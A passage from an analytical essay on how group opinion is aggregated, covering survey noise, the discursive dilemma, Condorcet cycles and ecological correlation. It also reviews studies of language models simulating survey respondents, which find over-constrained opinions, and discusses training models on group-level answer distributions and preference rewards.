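Support will be about 54% in every wave. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 1000), or 1.6 points, so nearly all surveys will find between 51% and 57%. Only a panel, which surveys the same people each time, would reveal that just 60% of them give the same answer twice.

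The random answers also hide real changes. If the people with opinions moved from 70% to 100% support, the total would rise only six points, to 60%. Any smaller shift among these people would count as stability under Page and Shapiro's threshold.

Page and Shapiro answer the charge that people are just tossing coins by pointing out that survey results don't cluster around 50%. If 80% of people tossed fair coins, support would stay between 40% and 60%. A proposal with 80% support can have at most 40% coin-tossers. But this limit applies only to fair coins, and people without an opinion may lean the same way, as they did in Erikson's version of the model.

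When some people answer at random, the rest have more influence on the result. *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality* points out that well-informed people answer less randomly and tend to be richer, so surveys can overstate how conservative a population is on economic questions. Suppose half of a group is rich and half is poor. Among the rich, 40% have an opinion on a new benefit, and 30% of these support it. Among the poor, only 10% have an opinion, and 70% of these support it. If everyone else tosses a coin, the survey will show 47% support. If everyone had an opinion and supported the benefit at the same rate as the informed people in their class, support would be 50%.

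### Errors that people share

Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction. Suppose each person's error has a part that everyone shares, with variance *σ*²_c, and an independent part of their own, with variance *σ*²_e. The variance of the error in the average of *n* people is then

$$\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

A larger survey shrinks only the second term. If a question's wording adds five points to support, it does so whether the survey reaches a thousand people or a million.

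The same limit applies to Condorcet's jury theorem, which Page and Shapiro use to explain how the public can be wiser than its members. If 10,001 people judge independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. That falls to about 2% if a shared misconception lowers each person's chance to 49%.

The political scientist Larry Bartels tested whether voters' errors cancel out in the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He used the choices of well-informed voters to estimate how less informed voters with similar social characteristics would have voted if they had known more. He found that a person's actual probability of voting for a candidate differed from this estimate by about ten percentage points on average, and that incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate.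 In *The Irrational Electorate* (2008), he reports that the average gap in the overall result was three points. Most of the individual deviations therefore cancelled out, but enough remained to decide a close election. The estimates assume that uninformed voters would come to think like similar voters who already follow politics, which may not be true.

Similarly, Althaus (2003) finds in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* that the collective preferences measured by opinion surveys sometimes seem to represent the will of the people, but often don't. He mainly blames the public's limited and unevenly distributed knowledge of politics, not survey methods.

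It is less clear what counts as an informed answer to a question about values. Someone can be mistaken about a candidate's policies, but it is hard to see what fact they would have to learn to value tradition correctly. The more worrying shared errors in value profiles probably come from the questionnaire, as in the Cold War experiment on communist reporters.

### A majority profile that hardly anyone holds

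Even if every percentage is accurate, there may be no member who holds all the majority opinions. Suppose two groups answer ten yes-or-no questions, with a 60% majority on each. In one group, people's opinions on different questions are unrelated. The other group consists of two camps, of 60% and 40%, that disagree on every question.

| Majority opinions a person holds | Unrelated opinions | Two camps |
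|---|---|---|
| all ten | 0.6% | 60% |
| eight or nine | 16% | 0% |
| six or seven | 47% | 0% |
| one to five | 37% | 0% |
| none | 0.01% | 40% |

The two groups have the same marginal distributions, so they would get the same profile. In both, the average member holds six of the ten majority opinions, so a developer who checked only how often the profile matched members' answers would find 60% for each group. But in the group with unrelated opinions, the profile is partly right about almost everyone, while in the other it is completely right about 60% of members and completely wrong about 40%.

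Page and Shapiro's intelligent individual may therefore be someone who doesn't exist, however well the majority opinions fit together.

### Consistent members and an inconsistent group

Majority opinions can also contradict each other when every member is consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. In one example from *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002), a political party votes in January to reduce taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose the party has three members, who all agree that the country can afford either the tax cut or the extra defence spending without cutting other spending, but not both.

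| | Reduce taxes? | Spend more on defence? | Cut other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority answers favour both policies without the cuts that all three members consider necessary. The contradiction arises because a different pair of members supports each policy, and only member 1 supports both.

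The dilemma can occur even when all members agree on the conclusion. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Two of the three think the danger is serious, two think the guard would work, and two think they could bear the loss of pay. But no worker believes all three, so they all vote against giving up the rise.

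The party could follow its votes on taxes and defence and cut other spending, against the wishes of two members. Or it could reject those cuts, as the majority wants, and give up one of its other policies. A cleverer voting rule won't remove the need to choose. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments, counts all members equally, and treats every proposition in the same way.

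A group value profile can therefore depend on which questions the survey asked. If the survey asked the party's members only about taxes and defence, a developer who reasoned correctly from their answers would conclude that the party favours spending cuts. Asking about the cuts directly would show that most members oppose them.

Rankings of values cause a similar problem, which Condorcet discovered. Suppose three people rank security, freedom and equality.

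| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | security | freedom | equality |
| Person 2 | freedom | equality | security |
| Person 3 | equality | security | freedom |

Two of the three members rank security above freedom, two rank freedom above equality, and two rank equality above security. These preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*, so the majority prefers no value to both of the others. Averaging the ranks doesn't help much, because each value has an average rank of 2. That would suggest that the group is indifferent, although none of its members is.

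Arrow's theorem extends this problem from majority voting to a wide range of methods for combining rankings. List and Pettit (2004) compare it with their own result in a sequel to the earlier paper. Page and Shapiro acknowledge that their data can't show whether American majorities form cycles, because most of the surveys asked people only whether they favoured or opposed a single policy. They suspect cycles are uncommon in practice, since legislatures keep the same policies for years.

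Majorities can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent, and how often they do depends on how the rankings are distributed. If all six possible rankings of three values were equally likely, majorities in a large group would form a cycle about 9% of the time. They can't form one if everybody places the options along the same line, such as from left to right, and prefers options closer to their own position. This holds even if people disagree strongly about which position is best.

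Coherent members are not sufficient for a coherent group profile, and they are not necessary either. Suppose the group in which 80% answer at random is asked about proposals on taxes, defence and other spending. If the 20% with opinions split 70 to 30 between saying yes to everything and no to everything, the group will show 54% support for each proposal, which is a consistent programme. Yet seven in eight of the people who answer at random would change at least one of their three answers by the next interview.

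### Correlations between groups and between people

Values can be closely correlated across groups even when they are barely correlated among the groups' members. A correlation between the averages or percentages of whole groups is called an *ecological correlation*. The sociologist William Robinson explained why the two can differ in his 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. Across the nine regions of the United States in 1930, he found a correlation of 0.946 between the percentage of people who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate. Among individuals, the correlation was only 0.203.

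The two correlations can have opposite signs. Immigrants were somewhat more likely than other Americans to be illiterate, with a correlation of 0.118 among individuals. But the correlation across regions was −0.619, because immigrants tended to live where illiteracy was low.

The ecological correlation depends only on each region's marginal distributions, such as how many people are immigrants and how many are illiterate. The individual correlation depends on how many are both. Robinson derived an equation that connects them. Written with the intraclass correlations of the two variables, *I*_X and *I*_Y, it is

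$$r = \sqrt{I_X I_Y}\; r_B + \sqrt{(1-I_X)(1-I_Y)}\; r_W$$

Here *r* is the correlation among all individuals, *r*_B is the correlation between the groups' averages, and *r*_W is the average correlation within groups. Suppose a tenth of the variation in each of two values lies between countries. If the correlation is 0.8 between countries and zero within them, the correlation among all individuals is 0.08.

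*The Renaissance of Political Culture or the Renaissance of the Ecological Fallacy?* (Seligson, 2002) applied this reasoning to a claim by Ronald Inglehart, one of the researchers behind the World Values Survey's cultural dimensions. Inglehart had found that trust in other people, life satisfaction and opposition to revolutionary change were correlated across countries. He called this combination a civic culture and linked it to stable democracy.

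Seligson looked for the same combination among individuals within each country. Using data from 1990, he calculated 127 correlations between the three attitudes. Only 49 were statistically significant in the expected direction, and another 13 were significant in the opposite direction. In a survey of 1,000 people, a correlation of about 0.06 is significant, so the other 65 were probably tiny. Measurement error would weaken these correlations, but correcting for a reliability of one half would only double them.

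Seligson concluded that the national pattern was probably spurious. Trust stopped predicting how democratic a country was once he controlled for average income. Trust and satisfaction may therefore both be high in some countries because wealth encourages both, without one attitude leading a person to the other.

*Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2010) defends national averages. It points out that economists average people's incomes without objection. It also argues that Robinson showed only that a relationship found among groups may not hold among individuals, or the reverse, which doesn't make averages illegitimate. Countries' scores on the paper's two cultural dimensions correlated at 0.92 and 0.95 between successive rounds of the survey. The two dimensions also accounted for over 70% of the variation between countries in ten indicators.

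These figures are good evidence that nations have lasting and orderly differences, but they don't show that individuals do. Averaging removes most of the variation within countries. If a tenth of the variation in an answer lies between countries, averages of 1,000 respondents will have a reliability of about 0.99 even if individual answers are mostly noise.

If a country has no data on life satisfaction, a developer can estimate its average satisfaction from its average level of trust, provided the two are strongly correlated across countries. But that correlation doesn't justify making a simulated citizen more satisfied because that citizen trusts others. That requires a correlation among people within the country, which for these two attitudes is often close to zero.

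### Norms, institutions and deliberation

A church has a doctrine and a forum has rules, whatever their members would tell an interviewer. Perhaps these are a better guide to a community's values than a tally of members' private answers. Althaus notes that much of democratic theory doubts that adding up people's preferences can reveal the common good, partly because their preferences may conflict with their interests. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, whom he cites, went further and concluded that public opinion does not exist except as an artifact of polling.

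List and Pettit's work suggests that an organized group can have consistent views of its own by committing to a charter or to its past decisions and accepting what follows from them. If the party treats its votes on taxes and defence as binding, it will cut other spending even though two of its three members oppose the cuts. Those members could still recognize the cuts as the party's policy, and critics could hold the party to it.

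For such groups, a profile based on official commitments may be more coherent than one based on a survey, and more useful for a model that has to speak for the organization. But it gives extra weight to whoever writes the rules. For example, a profile based on a forum's rules could easily miss the wish for more democracy that Weld and colleagues found among ordinary Reddit users. Informal norms depend less on officials, but Groenendyk and colleagues found that many people know their side's norms and reject them.

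Deliberation might do better, because members can hear each other's reasons and revise their views before the group decides. It could also lead them to arrange the options along the same line, which would prevent cycles. But it doesn't always produce agreement. The three workers in List and Pettit's example discussed the safety guard before they voted, and they still faced the dilemma. A developer also can't learn what a group would conclude after a discussion by surveying people who haven't had it.

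This defence of group values works best for groups that can make decisions. A nation has a parliament and courts, and a church may have a governing council. Online forums have rules too, but these mostly cover members' behaviour, so they offer little guidance on pensions or abortion. Demographic categories, such as people aged 50 to 64 or people with a university degree, have no charter and never meet to decide anything. Their members may share some norms, but on most questions a developer has only a tally of their answers.

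## Do language models copy the loose structure of human opinion?

A developer who has only a tally of a group's answers can try to simulate the group's members. In *persona prompting*, the developer describes a person to a language model, such as a 45-year-old white man who strongly identifies as a Republican, and asks the model to answer a survey question as that person. Repeating this with hundreds of descriptions produces a simulated public. If the simulated people combined opinions as real people do, their answers could supply the joint distribution that the tally lacks.

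Researchers usually check a simulated public one question at a time, so they can't tell whether the model has copied how loosely people's opinions are connected. In the invented example at the start, a model could simulate group B, whose members' two opinions were unrelated, as the sharply divided group A and still pass this check.

Williams and colleagues had a small model, Phi-3-mini, answer World Values Survey questions for ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They compared persona prompting with OpinionGPT, a version of the model with extra training on Reddit forums where members of each group answer questions. OpinionGPT came closer to the groups' real answers on single questions, but persona prompting came closer to the human correlations between questions. Both matched those correlations poorly, with agreement of only 0.09 for OpinionGPT and 0.16 for persona prompting,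 compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human data.

These are correlations between the averages of ten groups, so they don't show how opinions combine within a person. Testing that requires comparing simulated individuals with real ones.

### Opinions that fit together too well

Bang, Kim and Min (2026) made this comparison with three American surveys in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. In the first, 622 people in the control group of an experiment with newspaper opinion pieces answered 14 questions on subjects such as climate, taxes and veterans' care, and most answered again ten days later. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey, with 856 respondents and 12 questions. In the third, 1,284 people gave their views on five areas of federal spending.

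For each respondent in the test half of the data, a model received the person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, then answered the same questions. Each number in the table is the model's result divided by the human one, so 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model and survey | Correlation between unrelated issues | Gap between parties | Spread within parties | Variation explained by party |
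|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, opinion pieces | 1.73 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, General Social Survey | 2.36 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, spending | 1.58 | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma-4-26B, opinion pieces | 2.80 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma-4-26B, General Social Survey | 3.23 | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
| Gemma-4-26B, spending | 2.04 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, opinion pieces | 4.65 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

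Language models' answers on unrelated issues were about 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's, a pattern called *over-constraint*. Two separate human samples differed by no more than 8% on this measure. Political party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in people's.

If party explains 10% of the variation in answers among real members of two equally large parties, the earlier formulas give a 74% overlap between the parties' answers. GPT-6.1-Sol made the gap between the parties 2.23 times as wide as the real one, and the spread within them only 0.41 times as wide. With those errors, party would explain about 77% of the variation, and the overlap would fall to 7%.

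Noise in people's answers weakens their correlations, but this would not fully explain why the models' correlations are stronger. Qwen's answers were noisier than people's, so correcting both for noise would widen the difference. GPT-6.1-Sol's answers were 1.38 times as reliable as people's, but dividing 4.65 by 1.38 still leaves its correlations 3.4 times as strong as people's. The evidence from GPT-6.1-Sol is also weaker because it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have encouraged consistency, and because Bang and colleagues tested it on only one survey.

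Bang and colleagues adjusted the models' answers on the opinion-piece survey until the overall distribution for every question matched the human one. After this adjustment, correlations between unrelated issues were still 1.54 times the human level for Qwen and 2.43 times for Gemma.

### Why added randomness doesn't help

To make simulated people less alike, researchers have raised the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model choose its less likely answers more often. They have also told the model that real people hold mixed views, or given each persona a life story.

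These remedies can lower the correlations just by adding noise. Suppose two opinions correlate at 0.15 among real people and 0.30 among simulated ones, and both groups' answers have a reliability of 0.7. If a higher temperature cuts the simulated reliability to 0.35, the simulated correlation also halves, to 0.15. It then matches the human figure, but only because the simulated people have become much less consistent from one interview to the next.

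This is roughly what happened with Qwen. With the usual remedies, its answers on the opinion-piece survey were only 33 to 59% as reliable as people's. The simulated people moved to the other side of an issue in 14.9 to 18.1% of cases, about twice the 8.1% rate among real people over ten days.

Bang and colleagues then made the same personas answer consistently. They measured error as the total difference between the simulated and human correlations; the same measure gives 1.10 between two human samples. The error rose from about 1.5 to between 2.24 and 2.54 for the four types of persona they tested this way, so the remedies had hidden the excess constraint without removing it.

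With Gemma, by contrast, most remedies left answers nearly as reliable as people's, but its answers on unrelated issues remained 1.7 to 2 times too closely correlated. Telling either model to avoid the party line also made personas from the same party more alike. With that instruction, all of Gemma's personas gave the same answer about whether an atheist should be allowed to teach.

### Simulated people with lasting differences

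Bang and colleagues concluded that simulated people need lasting differences. Their method, latent-predisposition personas, gives each persona three sets of randomly chosen traits in addition to the usual description.

1. A level of political engagement, which is high for 25% of personas, medium for 35% and low for 40%.
2. The importance of six values, such as tradition, security and personal success. Each is "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important, with equal probability.
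3. A departure from the persona's usual politics on each subject. For example, a liberal Democrat may be "noticeably more conservative" than similar people on taxes.

The number of departures from typical views depends on a persona's political engagement, because constraint is strongest among people who follow politics. Highly engaged personas hold typical views on every subject, those with medium engagement on 48% of subjects, and those with low engagement on 19%.

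The method then makes each persona's answers more consistent by *sharpening* the model's probabilities. If *p* is the probability of an answer, its new probability is proportional to

$$p^{1/\tau}, \qquad \tau = 0.15$$

With three options at 50, 30 and 20%, sharpening raises the first to about 97%. Finally, the method adjusts the answers to match published survey totals, usually for each party separately.

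On the opinion-piece survey, this brought Qwen's reliability to 95% of the human level and its correlations between unrelated issues to 110%. Simulated people changed sides in 7.4% of cases, close to the 8.1% for real people. When Bang and colleagues compared methods at the same reliability, theirs had the lowest correlation error for both open models on all three surveys. For Qwen on the opinion-piece survey, the error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative.

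A longer description alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Bang and colleagues replaced the traits with irrelevant ones such as hobbies, the error was 2.10. The departures on particular subjects mattered most, and they resemble the lasting personal opinions that Lauderdale and colleagues found in real people.

The method also gives its disengaged personas unusual but firm opinions, which is closer to Achen's explanation of unstable answers than to Converse's non-attitudes. Bang and colleagues defend this choice by noting that real people with weaker party ties answered no less consistently over ten days. Reliability was 0.75 for independents and 0.65 for strong partisans. But strength of partisanship is a poor proxy for political knowledge, which Freeder and colleagues found to be closely linked to stable answers.

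Several problems remained:

- The error was still well above the 1.10 between two human samples.
- Gemma's personas became too stable, changing sides in only 0.4% of cases.
- With GPT-6.1-Sol, the method reduced the error from 3.91 to 2.47 when the researchers matched overall totals. When they matched each party's totals, it did worse than the ordinary persona, at 2.22 against 1.91. The model applied a stated departure to every question on that subject, so answers within a subject became too alike.
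- The departures didn't carry over to subjects that the description left out. On those, the correlations with other subjects were still about 1.5 times too strong.
- Simulated people overreacted to persuasion. News-style messages moved real opinions by about 0.10 standard deviations and those of Qwen's ordinary personas by 0.64. The new method reduced this only to between 0.39 and 0.48.

The method also assigns invented traits at random, so the simulated public can have a realistic amount of personal variation without containing the combinations of views that real people hold. A developer can't learn what a group thinks about an unfamiliar subject from these random differences.

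Harry and Feng (2026) argue in *Personas Are Not People* that no fixed description, however detailed, can reproduce the behaviour specific to a population and its circumstances. Their proof rests on two assumptions. Human survey answers do depend on context, as in the Cold War experiment on communist reporters.

### Simulating 14,000 Europeans

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found a similar problem without mentioning parties, so it may not depend on the unusually clear package of opinions that American parties offer models to copy. They took 500 people from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey and described each person to two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The descriptions included the person's country, nine facts about their life, and their answers to 21 questions about personal values. The models then answered 15 other questions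 on subjects such as trust, immigration, climate and religion. Suchecki and Florès asked each question separately, so a model's earlier answers couldn't affect later ones.

To measure how many independent patterns the answers contained, Suchecki and Florès used the *participation ratio*. It comes from the eigenvalues *λ* of the table of correlations, which show how much variation each underlying pattern accounts for. With 15 questions, it can also be written using the average squared correlation between two different questions:

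$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2} = \frac{15}{1 + 14\,\overline{r^2}}$$

The ratio is 15 if all the answers are unrelated and 1 if they are all perfectly correlated. It was 9.67 for real people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. By the formula, these ratios imply typical correlations of about 0.20 among people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini.

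Noise in people's answers could explain part of this difference. GPT-5-mini's answers had a reliability of 0.83, so its correlation without noise would be about 0.44. If people's answers had a reliability of 0.7, similar to that in the opinion-piece survey, their correlation would rise to 0.28. At a reliability of 0.45, it would equal the model's. The evidence for fewer dimensions depends on people's answers being reasonably reliable. Suchecki and Florès couldn't check this because the survey interviewed each person only once.

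Their evidence that the descriptions determined the models' answers too strongly is harder to dismiss. The 31 attributes predicted 19% of the variation in people's answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Noise in the human answers could account for this difference only if the reliability of a typical answer were as low as about 0.22.

The models also predicted individual people's answers only weakly. Their answers correlated with the real person's at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, while a simple statistical model trained on other respondents and given the same attributes reached 0.44. The two language models therefore missed much of what could be predicted from the description alone.

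One reason is that the models relied more on values that sounded related to the question, even though where people lived was often the best guide to their opinions. On whether to support reducing income differences, how much a person valued equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 14% in people's. People often don't make these connections, for example between equality and gender equality in Turkey.

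Suchecki and Florès tested this dependence by removing the three most influential attributes for each question from the descriptions given to GPT-5-mini. The descriptions then explained about half as much variation in the model's answers. The answers also became more uniform, as the most common answer's share rose from 45% to 55%.

Asking GPT-5-mini repeatedly to answer as the same persona didn't restore the missing variety either. The variation between its answers was only 12% of the variation among real people that the persona description left unexplained.

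The exact figures warrant caution. The descriptions always listed the values just before the question, which may have increased the values' influence. They also introduced each person as a "consumer", an odd role for questions about religion and politics.

### Flattened or caricatured groups

Earlier research often described simulated groups as *flattened*, with too little variety, while other researchers described them as *caricatured*, with group characteristics exaggerated. Bang and colleagues found both problems together. Models made members of each group too alike and the groups too different from each other.

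In an extreme example from *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. Caricature also appears in personas written by models. *A Tale of Two Identities* compared 1,512 of these personas with descriptions written by people and found that the models put disproportionate emphasis on race.

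But models don't always exaggerate differences. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), people rated headlines as more accurate if the headlines suited their politics. GPT 5.2 reproduced this gap at 86% of its real size and Gemma at only 36%, while Llama showed no such gap. The method of asking matters too. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that models asked to estimate a group's whole distribution of answers tended to make ideological groups look less united than they were. A developer therefore can't correct every model by shrinking group differences by a fixed amount.

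Exaggerated differences also don't improve individual predictions. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, using American answers to 31 World Values Survey questions. Two small models answered the questions either without a description of a person or as a person with up to eight characteristics, including age, education, income and religion.

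| Share of answers matching the real person's | Without a persona | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would have matched 27.3%. The models did better, but the personas added almost nothing. Either the models used the personas badly or the characteristics in them reveal little about people's values. Taday Morocho and colleagues didn't test how well a statistical model could do with the same information, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Larger models might do better.

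### Too coherent outside politics

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, examined a topic with no party line. In their survey data, 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about changes at work, their engagement and their performance. They had 37 models answer as these employees and scored the models' answers on six kinds of similarity to the real data, including correlations and reliability.

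The best model scored 0.81, slightly below the 0.82 scored by a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial answers with a given distribution for each question and given correlations between questions. The copula had learned both the distributions and the correlations from other employees' answers. The real answers of the 100 people being simulated scored 0.89.

The models generally got the direction of relationships right, but their answers were too coherent and too similar. The spread of a simulated person's answers across the questions was 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for real employees. The simulated data also contained significant indirect effects, in which one attitude affects another through a third, on four of seven paths where the real data showed none.

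Group differences were more realistic than in the political studies. Changing only a persona's job role moved its answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44. Over-constraint can therefore occur without exaggerated group differences.

### Possible causes

Part of the problem may come from asking a model for one answer about a person it knows little about. Suppose two opinions each correlate at 0.3 with party but are otherwise unrelated. Among real people, they would correlate at 0.09. If a model gives every Democrat the average Democratic answer and every Republican the average Republican one, each answer is a good guess and the group averages are correct, but the correlation between the two opinions rises to an unrealistic 1.

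This can't be the whole explanation, because the models also exaggerated how much the descriptions mattered. Guesses based on accurate averages would vary less than real answers, since they leave out personal differences. In the European study, variation from the descriptions should have been about 19% of the total variation among people, but it was 62% for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini.

Training text may explain some of this exaggeration. People who follow politics closely have the most tightly connected opinions, and they probably write much of the political text that models learn from. A model might learn their combinations of opinions and apply them to everyone. The European study offers slight evidence for this. In it, 80% of Gemini's personas and 89% of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33% of people. Only 0.1% were "not at all interested", compared with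 20%.

But a tendency to give respectable answers would produce the same pattern, and none of these studies tested the explanation by training otherwise identical models on text from more and less engaged people. Bang and colleagues instead tested a possible remedy, giving disengaged personas more departures from their party's positions. This made the answers more reliable but slightly worsened the correlations, raising Qwen's error from 1.60 to 1.68.

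Another possible cause is training on human feedback, which developers use to make models helpful and safe. Suchecki and Florès cite evidence that this training makes a model's output less varied, but acknowledge they haven't shown that it caused their results.

In the Lithuanian study, neither an instruction to avoid bias nor examples of real people's answers closed the gap. Larger or newer models don't seem to solve the problem either, since GPT-6.1-Sol had the most excessive constraint of the three models that Bang and colleagues compared. But those models differ in many ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about size.

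### What models get right

Models can be fairly good at estimating *which* opinions go together across a population. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, asked 376 Americans how much they agreed with 64 statements on a wide range of subjects. They gave GPT-4o one answer at a time and asked it to predict another. The correlations between the answers it received and those it predicted were themselves correlated with the human correlations at 0.77.

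Similar wording could make this task easy, so Ma and Powell repeated the comparison using only pairs of statements with little similarity in meaning. The match was still 0.72. GPT-4o could therefore relate opinions on subjects such as guns and climate change, which have no obvious connection but go together in American politics. The match was much closer than the 0.16 that Williams and colleagues found for Phi-3-mini, but GPT-4o is a far more capable model and had an easier task, since it only had to predict American opinions.

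GPT-4o's estimated correlations were much too extreme, with many near −1 or 1, while the human correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76. This was partly due to how Ma and Powell calculated each estimate, which was from five predictions, one for each possible answer to the first statement. If those answers run from 1 to 5 and the predictions are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, the correlation is 0.89, although the prediction barely changes. The order of the estimates is therefore more informative than their size.

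Groenendyk and colleagues found a similar difference in people, who described their side's norms as more coherent than their own opinions were. A model can reproduce which opinions usually go together without reproducing how often people hold other combinations. A developer could use GPT-4o to guess whether views on guns are more strongly related to views on climate change or on trade, but would need answers from real people to learn how strong either relationship is.

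## What does weak constraint mean for training on group-level targets?

Language models exaggerate how strongly people's opinions correlate, so a developer who has a group's real answers can usually do better by training on them than by prompting with personas. How much weak constraint matters depends on the training objective and on what the developer uses the model for.

### Matching the answers to each question

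The most direct objective is to match the distribution of a group's answers. Given a question, its answer options and the group's name, the model is trained to bring its probability for each option closer to the share of the group that chose it. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models this way on 3,229 questions and 22 American groups. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used 150 World Values Survey questions and 46 countries.

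Both teams minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a share *p*ₐ of the group chose answer *a*, and the model gives that answer the probability *m*ₐ, the penalty for the question is

$$\sum_a p_a \ln\frac{p_a}{m_a}$$

The penalty is zero when the model's probabilities equal the group's shares, and largest when the model almost rules out an answer that many people gave. For a group that splits 60 to 40, predicting an even split gives a penalty of 0.02, while predicting 90 to 10 gives 0.31. This objective therefore discourages a model from making a divided group look united.

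The total penalty is the sum over questions, so it doesn't depend on which answers came from the same person. Training would be identical for the invented groups A, B and C from the first example. Weak constraint does no harm here because the objective doesn't use constraint.

Some developers reduce the distribution of answers to a single answer. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (October 2026), Qi, Wang and Wang trained models on 94 World Values Survey questions, with one label per question. They compared using the mean, the median and the most common answer as the label. These can differ a lot. If 40 of 100 people choose 1 on a ten-point scale, 25 choose 5 and 35 choose 10, the most common answer is 1, but the median is 5 and the mean is about 5. A model trained on the median would present this polarized group as moderate. Qi and colleagues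 also had a language model reword each question twenty times, turning 75 questions into 1,500 training examples. The rewordings may help a model recognize the question, but they add no information about how people differ.

### One reward model for everyone

Most chatbots learn from comparisons between replies instead of survey shares. Developers ask people which of several replies they prefer, then fit a *reward model*, which gives each reply *y* a score *r*. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers *y* to *y*′ is

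$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

The reward model gives each reply only one score, so it treats disagreement between people as noise around a shared preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when people really disagree, the model ranks replies by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer a reply to the alternatives.

Suppose 100 members of a group compare three replies about what grown children owe their parents. The first reply stresses duty, the second stresses independence, and the third seeks a balance.

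| Reply | 55 members rank it | 45 members rank it | Average share preferring it to another reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | first | last | 55% |
| Balance | second | first | 72.5% |
| Independence | last | second | 22.5% |

A majority prefers the duty reply to each of the others, but the balanced reply gets the highest reward. If members compare every pair equally often, the fitted model predicts that 63% of them prefer the balanced reply to the duty reply, but only 45% do. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't correct this, because the error comes from using the same reply scores for every member.

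*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support. That can be a sensible way to choose one reply for a mixed audience, but the result is a poor description of what the group thinks. It also depends on which replies were offered. Without the independence reply, the duty reply would have won by 55 to 45.

The next stage of training can make a model almost always give a reply that only a modest majority prefers. Developers train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the standard form of this training, a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times *e*^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the reply's reward and a smaller *β* allows larger changes. If 60% of members prefer reply A to reply B, the rewards differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the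 model originally gave the two replies equally often and *β* is 0.1, it will give reply A 98% of the time after training.

The Community Alignment dataset shows how much the choice of replies matters. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies independently from a model, only 15% of the sets contained one that leaned towards traditional values, averaged over the models they tested. When they instead asked for four replies together and told the model to make them represent diverse values, the figure rose to 60%, and the share of sets with a reply that leaned towards survival values rose from 30% to 53%. The more varied replies also worked better for teaching models a chosen value. Models fine-tuned on them beat the original model in about 70 to 90% of comparisons, whereas models trained on the less varied replies did little better than chance.

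However, an automated judge supplied the preferences for this test, and it applied the same value every time. The test therefore shows what training can learn from a perfectly consistent group. The people Zhang and colleagues surveyed in each of the five countries were less consistent than that.

A developer could use the dataset to measure disagreement, because it records which of its 3,603 annotators made each comparison, and at least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts. Ten people are too few to measure the split on any one prompt reliably, since the standard error of a 60% share would be about 15 percentage points. But across all the prompts, a developer could estimate quite precisely how often people from the same country disagree, and fit separate reward models to people with different preferences.

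### Learning a new group from a few answers

Many groups have answered only a few questions. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, add a small network to a language model and train it to fill in a group's missing answers. In each round, the training picks a group at random, reveals its answers to some questions and hides the rest. If *x* represents a question with one answer option and *y* is the share of the group that chose that option, the training maximizes

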